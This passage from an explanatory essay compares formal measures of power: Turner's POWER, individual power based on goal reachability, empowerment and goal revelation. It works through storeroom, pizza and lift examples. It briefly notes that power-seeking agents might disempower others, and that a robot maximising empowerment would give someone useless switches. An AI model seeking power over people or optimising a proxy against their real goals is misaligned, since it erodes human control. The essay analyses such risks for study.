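Turner and colleagues model a single agent, so everyone else is part of its environment. They leave open whether and when an agent that seeks POWER would tend to disempower others.

One person's power doesn't have to reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are all so meek that they would accept any toppings somebody suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, but only as long as nobody uses it against anyone else's wishes. If two friends want different toppings and neither will give way, at least one of them must lack the power to decide. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous in such cases, and says the conditions for this still need formal study.

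The pizza example also shows that adding up individual figures can overstate a group's empowerment. With eight possible pizzas, each of five friends has 3 bits of empowerment, but the group doesn't have 15 bits because it will still order only one of the eight pizzas.

### Power for real people

Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure in 2026 that uses a model of how a person behaves, instead of assuming that she makes the best possible choices. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give it as

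individual power = log₂ Σ C(*g*)^ζ, summed over every candidate goal *g*.

C(*g*) is the probability that the person would reach goal *g* if she pursued it, reduced where necessary to account for delay. Ana can get any of the four storerooms she wants, so C is 1 for each and her individual power is 2 bits.

The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. Suppose one tenant can get any of the four storerooms with probability 1/2, while a second can always get one particular storeroom but never the others. The first tenant has 1 bit of power if ζ is 1, 0 bits if ζ is 2, and −1 bit if ζ is 3, while the second has 0 bits in all three cases. Heitzig and Potham's assumptions require ζ to be more than 1, but this doesn't determine which tenant is more powerful.

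Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example to show how far empowerment can differ from this measure. A robot can give a person either seven switches that affect nothing she wants or the means to reach any of four goals. With the switches, she can flip one or do nothing at each of three steps, which gives 8³ possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals, she can reach one of the four at any of the three steps or never reach one, which gives 13 histories and 3.7 bits, so a robot trying to maximise her empowerment would give her the switches.

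They also examine *goal revelation*, the number of bits an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. It can't exceed her empowerment, and they prove that if her individual power is high enough, goal revelation must be high too. But an observer can learn what somebody wants without her getting it. If two of a lift's buttons are wired the wrong way round, someone who knows about the wiring can tell where each passenger meant to go, even when the passenger arrives at the wrong floor. In the paper's version of this example, goal revelation is 0.9 bits whether people reach their goals 90% of the time or never.

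To compare the measures in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments, each with 50 situations to choose between. The same situation was best by both empowerment and goal revelation 57.8% of the time. Two random choices among 50 would match only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than their description of it as close to a coin flip suggests. However, every outcome in the simulation was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches to distort the measure of empowerment.

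They also suggest a way to monitor how much influence users of an artificial system keep. It compares how often people get what they are trying for, P, with how often they would get it by chance, *q*:

P log₂ (P/*q*) + (1 − P) log₂ ((1 − P)/(1 − *q*)).

If people with eight possible goals succeed 90% of the time, and chance would give 1/8, the formula gives 2.25 bits. Goal revelation must be at least that high. Measuring success against chance in this way is close to Barry's comparison of success with luck. The formula also gives 0.19 bits if people never get what they want, because chance would produce some successes. Anyone using the formula therefore has to check whether the success rate P is above or below the chance rate *q*. They also need to know what people were trying to do, which records of a system's use may not show.

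### From one goal to many

We can also use the 2008 formula to measure ability. For every possible ranking of the four storerooms, we find the highest average score the tenant could get, and then we average these scores over all the rankings. The result measures the breadth that Morendil and Sotala took to be the mark of status.

| What the tenant can do | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Take any storeroom | 2 bits |
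| Take one particular storeroom, or enter the draw | 1.18 bits |
| Only enter the draw | 0.85 bits |

The tenant in the middle row scores the full 2 bits when he wants the storeroom he can take, as the hoaxer does when he wants a party cancelled. The tenant's average is much lower because he can do little to achieve other goals.

This calculation has the same form as POWER, with bits in place of rewards, which is a good formal reason to describe the ability to achieve goals as general-purpose optimisation power. That description fits POWER and individual power better than empowerment, which would count the useless switches. But the meaning of "general-purpose" depends on the choice of goals and their weights, and reasonable choices can reverse the order of two people, as in the examples of the veto and the tickets.

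The case that these formulas measure *status* is weaker. They don't distinguish between getting a storeroom from a helpful neighbour and breaking into one with a crowbar. A measure of social power would have to count only what a person can achieve through other people. Even that could miss status, because the oldest tenant's neighbours could keep standing up for him without adding to what he can achieve through them.
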